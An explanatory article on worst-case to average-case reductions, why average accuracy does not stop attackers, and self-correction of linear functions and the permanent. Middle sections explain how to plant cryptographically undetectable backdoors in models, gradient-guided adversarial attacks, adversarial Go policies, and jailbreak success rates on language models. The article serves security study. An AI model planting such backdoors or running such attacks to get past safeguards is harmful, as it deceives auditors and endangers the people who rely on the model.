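# Worst-case to average-case reductions and the use of machine learning for security

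## What do worst-case, average-case and reduction mean?

A worst-case to average-case reduction is a procedure that solves any input of a computational problem by calling a solver that is right only on most inputs, or sometimes only on a small share of them. Cryptographers have used such reductions for decades to argue that the problems behind their codes are hard. In machine learning, developers usually judge a trained model by its accuracy on a random sample of inputs, but anyone who relies on the model for security, for instance to detect malicious files, has to expect inputs that an attacker chose because the model gets them wrong. A reduction that turned accuracy on a random sample into correctness on every input would protect against such attacks, at least in principle.

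### Problems, distributions and error rates

A computational problem specifies which answers are correct for each input. Examples include multiplying two matrices and deciding whether a network contains a clique of size k, which is a set of k points that are all linked to one another. The phrase "most inputs" has no definite meaning until we specify how the inputs arise. In *Average-Case Complexity*, the standard survey of the field, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) therefore pair each problem with a probability distribution D over its inputs (strictly, one distribution for each input size n) and call the pair a distributional problem.

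The error rate of a program A is the probability that A answers wrongly on an input x from D:

ε = Pr_{x∼D}[A(x) is wrong].

Papers on reductions often give the success rate α = 1 − ε instead of the error rate ε. An average-case guarantee bounds ε for a stated distribution D. A worst-case guarantee requires the program to be correct on every input, including any an attacker chooses, so it doesn't depend on a distribution.

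Sampling can establish an average-case guarantee. If a program makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent inputs from D, then ε is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This test can't show whether the program is correct on a particular input outside the sample, and the bound doesn't apply to inputs from another distribution. *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), an MIT course by Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, lists verifying average-case quality and certifying worst-case correctness as separate aims.

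A low error rate can also be nearly worthless. Andrej Bogdanov's lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023) give the example of testing whether a random network of n points, in which a coin flip decides each link, contains a clique of size log n. For large n, more than 99% of such networks contain one, so a program that prints "yes" without reading its input has an error rate below 1%.

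### Wrong answers and "don't know"

Complexity theorists call this kind of solver a heuristic. It gives wrong answers on a small fraction of inputs and doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. An errorless heuristic never gives a wrong answer, but it outputs "don't know" on a small fraction of inputs.

An errorless heuristic exists for cliques of size 0.99 log n. The program picks a point, discards every point not linked to it, and repeats with the remaining points until none are left. The picked points form a clique. Each step roughly halves the candidates, so on most random networks the process lasts about log n steps. The program answers "yes" only if it has found a clique of the required size, and "don't know" otherwise. Most random networks also contain cliques of sizes between 1.01 log n and 1.99 log n, so always answering "yes" would still usually be correct. However, according to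 the University of Ottawa notes, nobody knows an efficient errorless heuristic for those sizes.

The difference matters when an attacker picks the input. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which an errorless heuristic must print either the right answer or "don't know" on every input that D can produce. The inputs that get "don't know" may carry at most 1/k of D's probability, where the user sets k and a larger k requires more running time. The ban on wrong answers is therefore a worst-case guarantee over the inputs D can produce, and only the frequency of "don't know" is an average. An attacker who searches those inputs for hard ones can force "don't know" every time, but cannot force an error. The guarantee does not cover inputs that D never produces, which an attacker can also try.

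### Reductions and black boxes

An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve on every input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers an efficient algorithm can check with the help of a short certificate, such as the clique itself when the problem is whether a graph contains a clique of a given size. It is not known whether P and NP are equal. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to undo, in the sense that, given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm finds a matching input with more than negligible probability. Bogdanov and Trevisan stress that encryption and digital signatures depend on one-way functions, which can exist only if P and NP differ.

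Black-box access to a program means being able to submit inputs and read the outputs without seeing the code or, for a trained model, the weights. A reduction is an algorithm M that solves a problem A with black-box access to a solver O for a problem B, which may be the same problem. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025) contains a formal version. It assumes that O solves B with some non-negligible probability over inputs from D, roughly at least one over a fixed power of n. Then for every input x of A,

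Pr_r[M^O(x; r) solves x] ≥ 2/3,

where r stands for M's own coin flips and the superscript for its calls to O. If M writes down all its calls before making any of them, the reduction is non-adaptive, in the terminology of *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013). That restriction matters mainly for impossibility results, which are easier to prove against non-adaptive reductions.

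The probability in the assumption is over inputs, while the 2/3 in the conclusion is over r alone and holds for every x. An attacker who picks x therefore gains nothing, provided M flips its coins afterwards. Repetition can make failure as unlikely as anyone wants. For example, if M can check answers, the probability that twenty independent runs all fail is at most (1/3)^20, about three in ten billion.

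Repetition does not help in this way with O itself, because a deterministic solver that is wrong on x is wrong on x every time. *Quantum Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for All Linear Problems* (Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is not enough for the solver to flag its own successes either, since for a general problem it remains unclear how to get from a flagged failure on x to the answer for x. A reduction has to find that answer by using other inputs on which O happens to be right, which requires the problem to have special structure.

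### One theorem, two readings

Matrix multiplication has that structure. Suppose a program runs in time T and correctly multiplies only a fraction α of all pairs of n × n matrices with entries from a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues, 2022) shows how to convert it into a randomised program that multiplies every pair correctly with high probability. When the field is large compared with 1/α, the running time grows by a factor proportional to 1/α⁴. Later work reduced this factor, and *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith, 2026) brought the running time down to about (T + n²)/α over every finite field. For a program that is right 1% of the time, the factor falls from on the order of a hundred million to on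 the order of a hundred.

Asadi and colleagues describe two ways to read such a theorem. One is as a method for building algorithms, in which someone writes an algorithm that works on a small fraction of inputs and the reduction turns it into one that works on all of them. This reading would suit users of machine learning, because a trained model is a program that works on most inputs and nobody knows how to train one that works on all.

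The same theorem also implies that if no fast program multiplies every pair of matrices, then no fast program multiplies even 1% of them, because the reduction would turn a program that handles 1% into one that handles them all. Cryptographers want this kind of hardness result because a code that is hard to break for only some keys is of little use to someone who picks a key at random. Bogdanov and Trevisan give an early example. Around 1980, Even, Yacobi and Lempel devised a cryptosystem for which an efficient way to break every key would also solve an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) efficiently, but an efficient attack breaks it for almost all keys.

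The discrete logarithm problem, which underlies several older cryptosystems, avoids this trap. The task is to find the exponent y, given g and g^y in a group such as the nonzero integers modulo a prime. Any instance can be disguised as a random one, so a program that solves 1% of instances can be used to solve them all. Therefore, if any instance is hard, 99% are. This guarantee holds for a fixed group, so it covers an attacker who chooses g^y but not one who chooses the group.

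Which reading a reduction supports can therefore depend on how much it covers. For systems of linear equations Mx = y, Couteau and colleagues turn a solver that succeeds on a small fraction of random systems into one that works for every right-hand side y, but only for almost every matrix M. The fraction of exceptional matrices is about 2^(−n^0.32), which shrinks quickly as n grows. These exceptions are acceptable in cryptography because an honest party picks M at random. Assuming that slightly more than that fraction of matrices is hard, the map from (M, x) to (M, Mx) is one-way in a weaker, "fine-grained" sense, meaning that inverting it takes noticeably longer than computing it, though still polynomial time. The exceptions do matter to a user who has to solve systems supplied by an adversary, since the adversary may know an exceptional M. Couteau and colleagues call finding a reduction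 without exceptions the main open problem of their work.

### What a learning guarantee ranges over

In machine learning nobody writes the solver by hand; a learning algorithm produces it from examples. Leslie Valiant's model of 1984, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is the usual way to state what such an algorithm guarantees. An unknown target function f, from a known class C, gives each input its correct label. The learner receives random examples (x, f(x)), with x from D, and outputs a hypothesis h, a program that predicts labels. In the form that Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give, the learner PAC-learns C over a family of distributions if, for every D in the family, every f in C and every ε and δ between 0 and 1,

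Pr[the learner outputs an h with Pr_{x∼D}[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the error rate of h. The outer probability is over the examples and the learner's coin flips, and it allows for an unlucky sample. Learning is distribution-free when the family contains every distribution.

The number of examples needed for this can be modest. If h agrees with all the examples and fits into ℓ bits, (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, whatever D is. With ℓ = 1,000, ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, that is about 70,000. Finding such an h in polynomial time is harder, and efficient distribution-free learners exist for few classes. One such class is the halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the input's coordinates with a threshold, and linear programming finds suitable weights for them.

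A distribution-free guarantee is worst-case over distributions but still average-case over test inputs. Another of Goldberg and colleagues' examples, learning rectangles in the plane, shows the difference. The target labels a point positive if it lies inside an unknown rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and the learner outputs the smallest such rectangle around the positive examples. That rectangle always lies within the true one, so every mistake falls in the border between the two. Given enough examples, the border has at most ε of D's probability, for any D, but h is wrong on every point in it. An attacker with black-box access can start from a point that h labels positive and move outwards until the label flips, and h will almost always be wrong just past the flip.

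A PAC learner can succeed under every distribution D and still output a hypothesis h that is wrong on the attacker's point. The learner receives examples from D before it outputs h, so a different D leads to a different h. The attacker chooses a point after h is fixed and does not draw it from any distribution the learner sampled. A single fixed program that succeeded under every distribution would have to be correct everywhere, because for any point there is a distribution that puts all its weight on it.

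Three things can vary in a learning guarantee. For a malware detector, they are the file being tested, the stream of files the training examples came from, and the true rule that separates malicious files from harmless ones.

| What varies | In distribution-free PAC learning | Example of a guarantee of the opposite kind |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | Average-case: a fresh input from D | A matrix multiplier that is right on every pair of matrices |
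| Input distribution | Worst-case: any D | A learner that works only when inputs are uniformly random |
| Target function | Worst-case: any f in the class C | A learner that predicts a cipher's output for most randomly generated keys |

A worst-case to average-case reduction would change the top row, because it would use an h with a small error rate to answer correctly on every test input. No general principle guarantees that such a reduction exists. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he named Heuristica, where some NP problems are hard in the worst case but every NP problem has an efficient algorithm that is right on almost all inputs. Nobody has shown that we don't live in such a world. Securing a learned model with a reduction therefore depends on whether the model's task has one and whether its guarantee covers the inputs an attacker chooses.

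## Why does high average accuracy not protect against an attacker?

Most models in use have no worst-case to average-case reduction, so their users have only an average-case guarantee. This follows from how developers train and test the models.

### Training and testing measure an average

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. A loss function ℓ gives each error a size. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, measure the quality of a learning algorithm by the expected loss of its output,

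ℓ_D(h) = E_{(x,y)∼D}[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where y is the correct label of x. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is simply the error rate ε. The training algorithm can't average over the whole of D, so it minimises the mean loss over the examples it has. An input that D produces once in a billion draws adds at most a billionth of the maximum loss to the average, and an error there makes almost no difference to the quantity that training minimises.

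Developers can use robust training, which replaces the loss at each input x with the largest loss at any point within a small distance of x. But training still averages these losses over x, and the algorithm has to search for a nearby point with high loss at every step.

A test set also measures an average. If the error rate is ε, then m independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^m, or about e^(−εm). This drops below 5% once εm exceeds ln 20, which is roughly 3. So if a model passes all m tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/m. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/m.

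To establish an error rate of one in a billion, a developer therefore needs about three billion tests without a failure. A computer that runs a thousand tests a second would finish in 35 days, but each test also needs a correct answer to compare with. Testing a malware detector would require three billion files that someone has already classified. At one cent per file, the labels would cost $30 million, and fewer than one in a billion of them could be wrong.

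### The cost of finding one error

An attacker needs only one input that fails. If the attacker draws inputs from D at random and can tell when one has worked, the search takes 1/ε tries on average. Testing therefore gives a defender very little margin, because m clean tests show only that this search would take at least about m/3 tries on average. After 10,000 clean tests, that is about 3,300 tries, which a script can run in minutes.

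Attackers usually start from something better than random inputs, such as a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting a language model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that one jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average about 70 tries against the first model and 18 against the second. These rates are averages over Gray Swan's collection of attacks and don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary conversations.

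Feedback can make the search even shorter. A lock with six ten-digit dials has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, sixty turns are enough to open it. Many models provide similar feedback because their confidence changes gradually as the input changes. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explains how attackers use it. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it. In Carlini's example, a classifier recognises a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change, it labels the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

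An attacker can use this method to search any model that developers can train with it. Carlini contrasts this with compiled software, where people have to hunt for bugs one by one.

The same talk shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Carlini tested a published defence for image classifiers that had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. Oddly, the defenders' own attack had raised accuracy to 100% on a sample of images. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

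### Backdoors that leave accuracy intact

In these examples, a model's accuracy is at least related to how much work a blind search takes. Goldwasser and colleagues show that accuracy can be no indication of security if the person who trains the model is dishonest. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications that it kept back, and the accuracy is as promised. But the company has planted a backdoor, and for a fee it tells customers which low-order digits to change in their applications so that the model approves the loan.

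The simplest version uses a checksum. The company divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. It then adds a component that takes over the model's output when every group's secret bit matches whether its number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even. For any given input, the chance of an accidental match is 2^(−n), which for n = 100 is less than one in 10^30. Yet someone who knows the bits can trigger the backdoor from any input by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group, plus one more coordinate to choose the output. But anyone who reads the weights can find the secret bits, and anyone who sees enough altered applications can work them out.

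A digital signature scheme fixes this. It has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice, people without the secret key cannot efficiently produce another valid one, except with negligible probability. Take a model h that outputs a number between −1 (reject) and 1 (approve), and divide its input into a main part w, a single bit y and a block σ as long as a signature. The company delivers the model

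h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get an application w approved, the company sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with the secret key and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is now the length of the signature, which is a small change if the input is much longer than n. The model contains only the public key, so it can check signatures but does not help anyone make them.

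"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Let A be any efficient test that queries a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every such A,

|Pr[A^h = 1] − Pr[A^h̃ = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) stands for a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every fixed c. In other words, every efficient test flags honest and backdoored models almost equally often. The proof is short. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a test that told them apart would have to submit one, and would thereby have forged it. Comparing accuracy on random samples is also an efficient test, so the two models have practically the same error rate on any distribution that the bank can sample efficiently.

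The 1/ε arithmetic does not apply here because the difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the secret key can create a triggering input by computing one signature, whatever the customer's application looks like, but finding such an input without the key is infeasible.

The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build digital signatures. Its main limitation is that the backdoor is undetectable only under black-box access. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that someone inspecting the weights can easily find the signature check. They would then know that the model has a backdoor, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

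Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are undetectable in the stronger, white-box sense. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the auditor in this setting sees every weight and the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. These constructions need more specific assumptions. One is that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. A worst-case to average-case reduction carries this hardness over to the random numbers. The other concerns sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

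Both backdoors work only for networks with one hidden layer. In the lattice version, the trainer triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the vector and reuse it. A more serious problem with this version, described in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), is that outsiders can efficiently find altered inputs at least as effective as the trainer's without any key, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives its owner no special power.

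Two constructions from 2026 come closer to networks that people use:

- Bogdanov and colleagues treat deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, and whose other layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Honest and backdoored weights are so similar statistically that no test, however slow, gains an advantage of more than about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. The owner of the backdoor can find, for any input, a different input with almost the same output, which could for instance hide a suspicious item behind a harmless one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find such pairs efficiently.
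- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, alter image classifiers that someone else has already trained. The trigger worked on more than 93% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so it did not remain fully intact, although a buyer who never had the original model couldn't measure the loss. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and it compares the backdoored weights with a noisy copy of the original ones.

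These results also limit what an audit of a finished model can achieve. Suppose a training algorithm produced models that no small change of input could fool. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in such models, then no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored models from the robust ones, even though the planter can fool the backdoored models with a small change to any input. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore ask for ways to neutralise backdoors without first detecting them.

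### Losing positions for superhuman Go programs

A dishonest trainer is a special case, but attackers also find errors that nobody planted. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect programs for the board game Go to be unusually hard to exploit: they play far better than any human on average, their opponents can only make legal moves, and they are trained solely to beat an opponent.

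Wang and colleagues beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by training another program solely to defeat it. This program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position. According to the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudges until the group can no longer be saved. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, and that one of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer.

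KataGo learned by playing itself, so it was highly accurate on positions that arise between two copies of KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this caused the weakness, since a program that plays only against its own style may never have to learn about rings. Amateur players grasp the defence easily.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three ways of repairing the programs:

- KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. The original attack stopped working altogether, but further training of the attacker, with 8% of the computation spent on the defence, brought its win rate from 0% back to 92%. Another attacker found a quite different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version.
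- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A freshly trained attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games.
- They replaced the type of neural network, in case the old design was to blame. The new program lost to ring attacks too.

The defences helped somewhat. The newest KataGo version in the study, from May 2024, lost 56% of games to the best ring attack when it searched deeply, while the unprotected version lost 97% at a shallower search. The nine-round defender also did better against its attacker when it searched more. But each defence protected mainly against the attacks it had trained on, and developing a new attack took far fewer resources than building the defence.

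### What it means for a safeguard to hold

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff also worked on the Go attacks, compared the safeguards of four leading language models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million variants. They ran 1,000 random variants and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The harmful requests concerned chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They called a variant universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

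| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For the two models that were jailbroken, expert guidance greatly reduced the number of variants an attacker had to try. Random search needed about 16 variants per universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert needed one to three for either model, even without tailoring the variants to it.

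For the two models with no successes in 1,000 random variants, the 3/m rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of variants drawn this way are universal jailbreaks. In a pool of 100 million, 0.3% is 300,000. The $14,000 figure is what random search would cost if 0.3% of variants worked, the highest share the test allows. The true cost could be much higher, but only for an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools.

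Timm and colleagues also excluded some of the strongest attacks from the test, those that adapt a prompt step by step to the model's responses. These attacks are the language-model counterpart of Carlini's guided search. In a check against human reviewers, the test's automatic grader missed about 24% of the responses that the reviewers counted as successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that withstanding the attacks in the test "is not a certificate of safety".

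Still, the difference between the models is real. If Claude Fable 5 had been as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 random variants would have been below one in ten million. The layers of safeguards that both developers had spent more than a year building evidently made widely known, low-resource attacks much less effective. In its 2023 essay, FAR.AI wrote that, to its knowledge, no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task had withstood a well-resourced attack. The 2026 comparison doesn't overturn that claim, because it deliberately used attacks that needed few resources, but making attacks need more resources can be worthwhile even without a guarantee of security.

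### When average accuracy is enough

Many models never face an attacker. No one picks the inputs to a weather forecasting model to make it fail, and most people who dictate a letter want the software to understand them. If the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, the expected harm per use is the error rate times the average harm from an error. A user can estimate both and decide whether the model is good enough.

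Suppose a company uses a model to read a million invoices a year. The error rate is 0.01% and the average error costs $50. The company should expect 100 errors and a loss of $5,000 a year, probably much less than it would pay people to check every invoice.

Now suppose that a fraudster finds an invoice that the model misreads and submits 1,000 versions of it that fail in the same way. If each error costs the company $5,000 instead of the average $50, the company loses about $5 million, a thousand times as much as before. Over the year, the model's accuracy drops only from 99.99% to 99.89%. The fraudster has changed both factors in the calculation by making errors on the fraudulent invoices certain and by choosing the most costly errors they can find instead of average ones.

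Cutting the model's error rate tenfold saves the company $4,500 a year when there is no fraudster. Against the fraudster, it helps only to the extent that it makes a misread invoice harder to find. A blind search would take 100,000 tries on average instead of 10,000, but a guided search might take hardly any longer.

Even without an attacker, average accuracy can be too weak a guarantee if a single error is ruinous. If a system is used a million times a year, has an error rate of one in a million, and each error costs a billion dollars, the expected loss is a billion dollars a year. Ruling out an error rate that high takes three million tests without an error. Testing against attackers helps here too because, as Carlini argues, a failure that a determined adversary can't cause is unlikely to happen by chance.

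## How can a program that is usually right be made right on every input?

For some functions, the answer at one input follows from the answers at other inputs. A user who doubts a program's answer at an input can then run the program on other inputs, drawn at random, and use its answers there to work out the one they need.

### One wrong answer in eight

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program P computes the parity of three bits correctly except on the input 101. The parity of 101 is 0, but P returns 1. P is wrong with probability 1/8 on a uniformly random input, and running it on 101 again gives the same wrong answer.

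Write x + u for the string that results from adding x and u bit by bit modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Parity is linear, which means that parity(x + u) = parity(x) + parity(u). Adding parity(u) to both sides gives

parity(x) = parity(x + u) + parity(u)

for every u. The table shows what happens if P supplies both terms on the right for x = 101.

| u | x* + u | P(x* + u) | P(u) | Sum (correct answer: 0) |
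|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the eight sums are right, so a majority vote gives the correct answer. The sum is wrong only when one of the two calls happens to be at 101 itself. The same count holds for every other nonzero input x, where the sum is wrong only for u = x* and u = x + x*. (At 000 the two calls are identical and always cancel to 0, which is correct.)

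P is always wrong at one input, and voting over repeated runs can't fix that because every run gives the same wrong answer. The sum is wrong at each nonzero input for only a quarter of the choices of u, so a vote over several random choices of u can correct it.

### Linear functions and a majority vote

Nobody can try all 2^100 values of u for strings of 100 bits, but a random sample is enough. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked this out in 1990 for a range of numerical functions. Call f linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix is linear, and so is taking the remainder after division by a fixed number, if one adds the remainders in the same modular way. To find f(x) from a program P that is usually right:

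1. Draw r uniformly at random from all inputs.
2. Compute P(r) + P(x − r).
3. Repeat with a fresh r each time and return the most common result.

The input r is uniformly random, and so is x − r, because each possible value of x − r comes from exactly one r. Each call therefore goes wrong with probability ε, whatever x is, and a trial goes wrong with probability at most 2ε. This bound holds even though the two calls aren't independent.

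With ε = 10%, a trial fails at most 20% of the time. The vote can only fail if at least half of the trials do. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent trials strays from its mean, gives

Pr[at least half of N trials fail] ≤ exp(−2N(1/2 − 2ε)²).

For N = 51 the exponent is −2 × 51 × 0.3² = −9.18, so the vote fails with probability at most about 1 in 10,000. (The exact binomial figure is below one in a million.) So 102 calls to a program that is wrong on a tenth of its inputs give an answer that is almost certainly right for any given input, including one that an attacker picks.

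The bound requires 2ε < 1/2, so the error rate must be below 25%. Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu (2026), in *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems*, state this condition in terms of the success rate. If P is right on a fraction 3/4 + c of inputs, each trial is right with probability at least 1/2 + 2c, and the number of trials needed grows as 1/c². At an error rate of 24%, getting the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong answer takes about 11,500 trials instead of 51.

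The method also works for multiplication, because multiplication is linear in each factor. If x is split at random into x₁ + x₂ and y into y₁ + y₂, then xy is the sum of four products, each with two random factors. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives a program that does this for multiplication modulo R. It calls the original program four times per trial. If the original program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, each trial is right at least three quarters of the time.

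A user still has to know that ε is small enough. For the malware detector of the previous section, most of the effort of finding out went into getting correct labels. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a test for linear functions that needs no correct answers. It draws x₁ and x₂ at random and checks whether P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x₁ + x₂). A program that always returns 0 would pass this check, so the test also compares outputs at neighbouring inputs. For remainders modulo R, P(z + 1) should equal P(z) + 1. With the constants that Warmbrand lists for modular multiplication, the test takes about 7,100 rounds of these checks. A program with an error rate of 1/16 or more then fails with at least 99% probability, and one with an error rate of at most 1/864 passes with at least 99% probability. The test gives no guarantee for error rates between these two.

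### The general definition

Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, give a definition that covers all these cases. A function f has a random self-reduction with k queries if there are two efficient procedures, σ and φ. From the input x and coin flips r, σ computes the queries, and φ combines the answers so that

f(x) = φ(x, r, f(σ(1, x, r)), …, f(σ(k, x, r)))

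for at least 3/4 of all r. In addition, the distribution of each query, taken by itself, may depend on the length of x but on nothing else about it. For linear functions the queries are r and x − r, and φ adds the two answers.

The formula contains f, not P, so it holds whatever program someone has written for f. A self-corrector uses P's answers in place of f's and takes a vote, so every function with a random self-reduction has a self-corrector. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994), in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility*, reported that all self-correctors known at the time used some form of random self-reduction, and left open whether every self-corrector must.

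### The permanent and a random line

Linear functions are easy to compute anyway. The permanent of a matrix is a much harder function that also has a random self-reduction. For an n × n matrix A it is

per(A) = Σ_π A_{1,π(1)} · A_{2,π(2)} · … · A_{n,π(n)},

where π runs over all n! ways of choosing one entry from each row and each column. If A records with ones and zeros which of n workers can do which of n jobs, per(A) counts the ways to give every worker a job. The determinant is the same sum with some of the signs changed, and it is easy to compute. The permanent is at least as hard as every problem in NP. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications computes the permanent over ordinary numbers. The blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) ranks it as the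 year's most important result in the field so far.

In 1991 Richard Lipton, building on work by Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum, pointed out that the permanent over a finite field has a random self-reduction. Suppose the entries are integers modulo a prime p. The permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the entries. Draw a matrix R uniformly at random and consider the matrices A + tR for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. They form a line that passes through A at t = 0. Along this line the permanent is a polynomial in the single variable t,

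q(t) = per(A + tR),

of degree at most n. Any n + 1 of its values determine such a polynomial, so the procedure runs P on A + R, A + 2R, …, A + (n + 1)R, finds the polynomial through the answers and returns its value at t = 0, which is per(A).

In a 2 × 2 example modulo 7, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and R has rows (2, 1) and (5, 3). The permanents of A + R, A + 2R and A + 3R are 3, 4 and 6. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial q(t) of degree at most two, so the permanent of A is q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3) = 9 − 12 + 6 = 3. Calculating it directly gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which is also 3 modulo 7.

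For any nonzero t, the matrix tR is uniformly random, so A + tR is too, whatever A is. Each call therefore fails with probability ε. The proof in Zhao (2007), in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16*, adds up these chances:

Pr[at least one of the n + 1 answers is wrong] ≤ (n + 1)ε.

If ε is at most 1/(3(n + 1)), this is at most 1/3, so each trial is right with probability at least 2/3, and a majority vote over many trials is very unlikely to be wrong. For n = 10, the tolerated error rate is 1/33, or about 3%. The field needs at least n + 2 elements because the line must contain n + 1 points other than A.

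The same method gives the permanent as an ordinary integer. In *Advanced Complexity Theory Lecture 16*, Corson (2003) computes the permanent modulo several primes larger than n + 1 and combines the remainders. A 10 × 10 matrix of zeros and ones has a permanent of at most 10!, or about 3.6 million, so the six primes from 13 to 31 are enough.

### Tolerating more errors

The tolerated error rate shrinks as the matrix grows, to 0.33% for n = 100, because n + 1 points are only just enough to determine the polynomial and a single wrong answer changes the result. A technique from error-correcting codes tolerates more errors by querying more points than necessary and looking for the polynomial that fits most of the answers.

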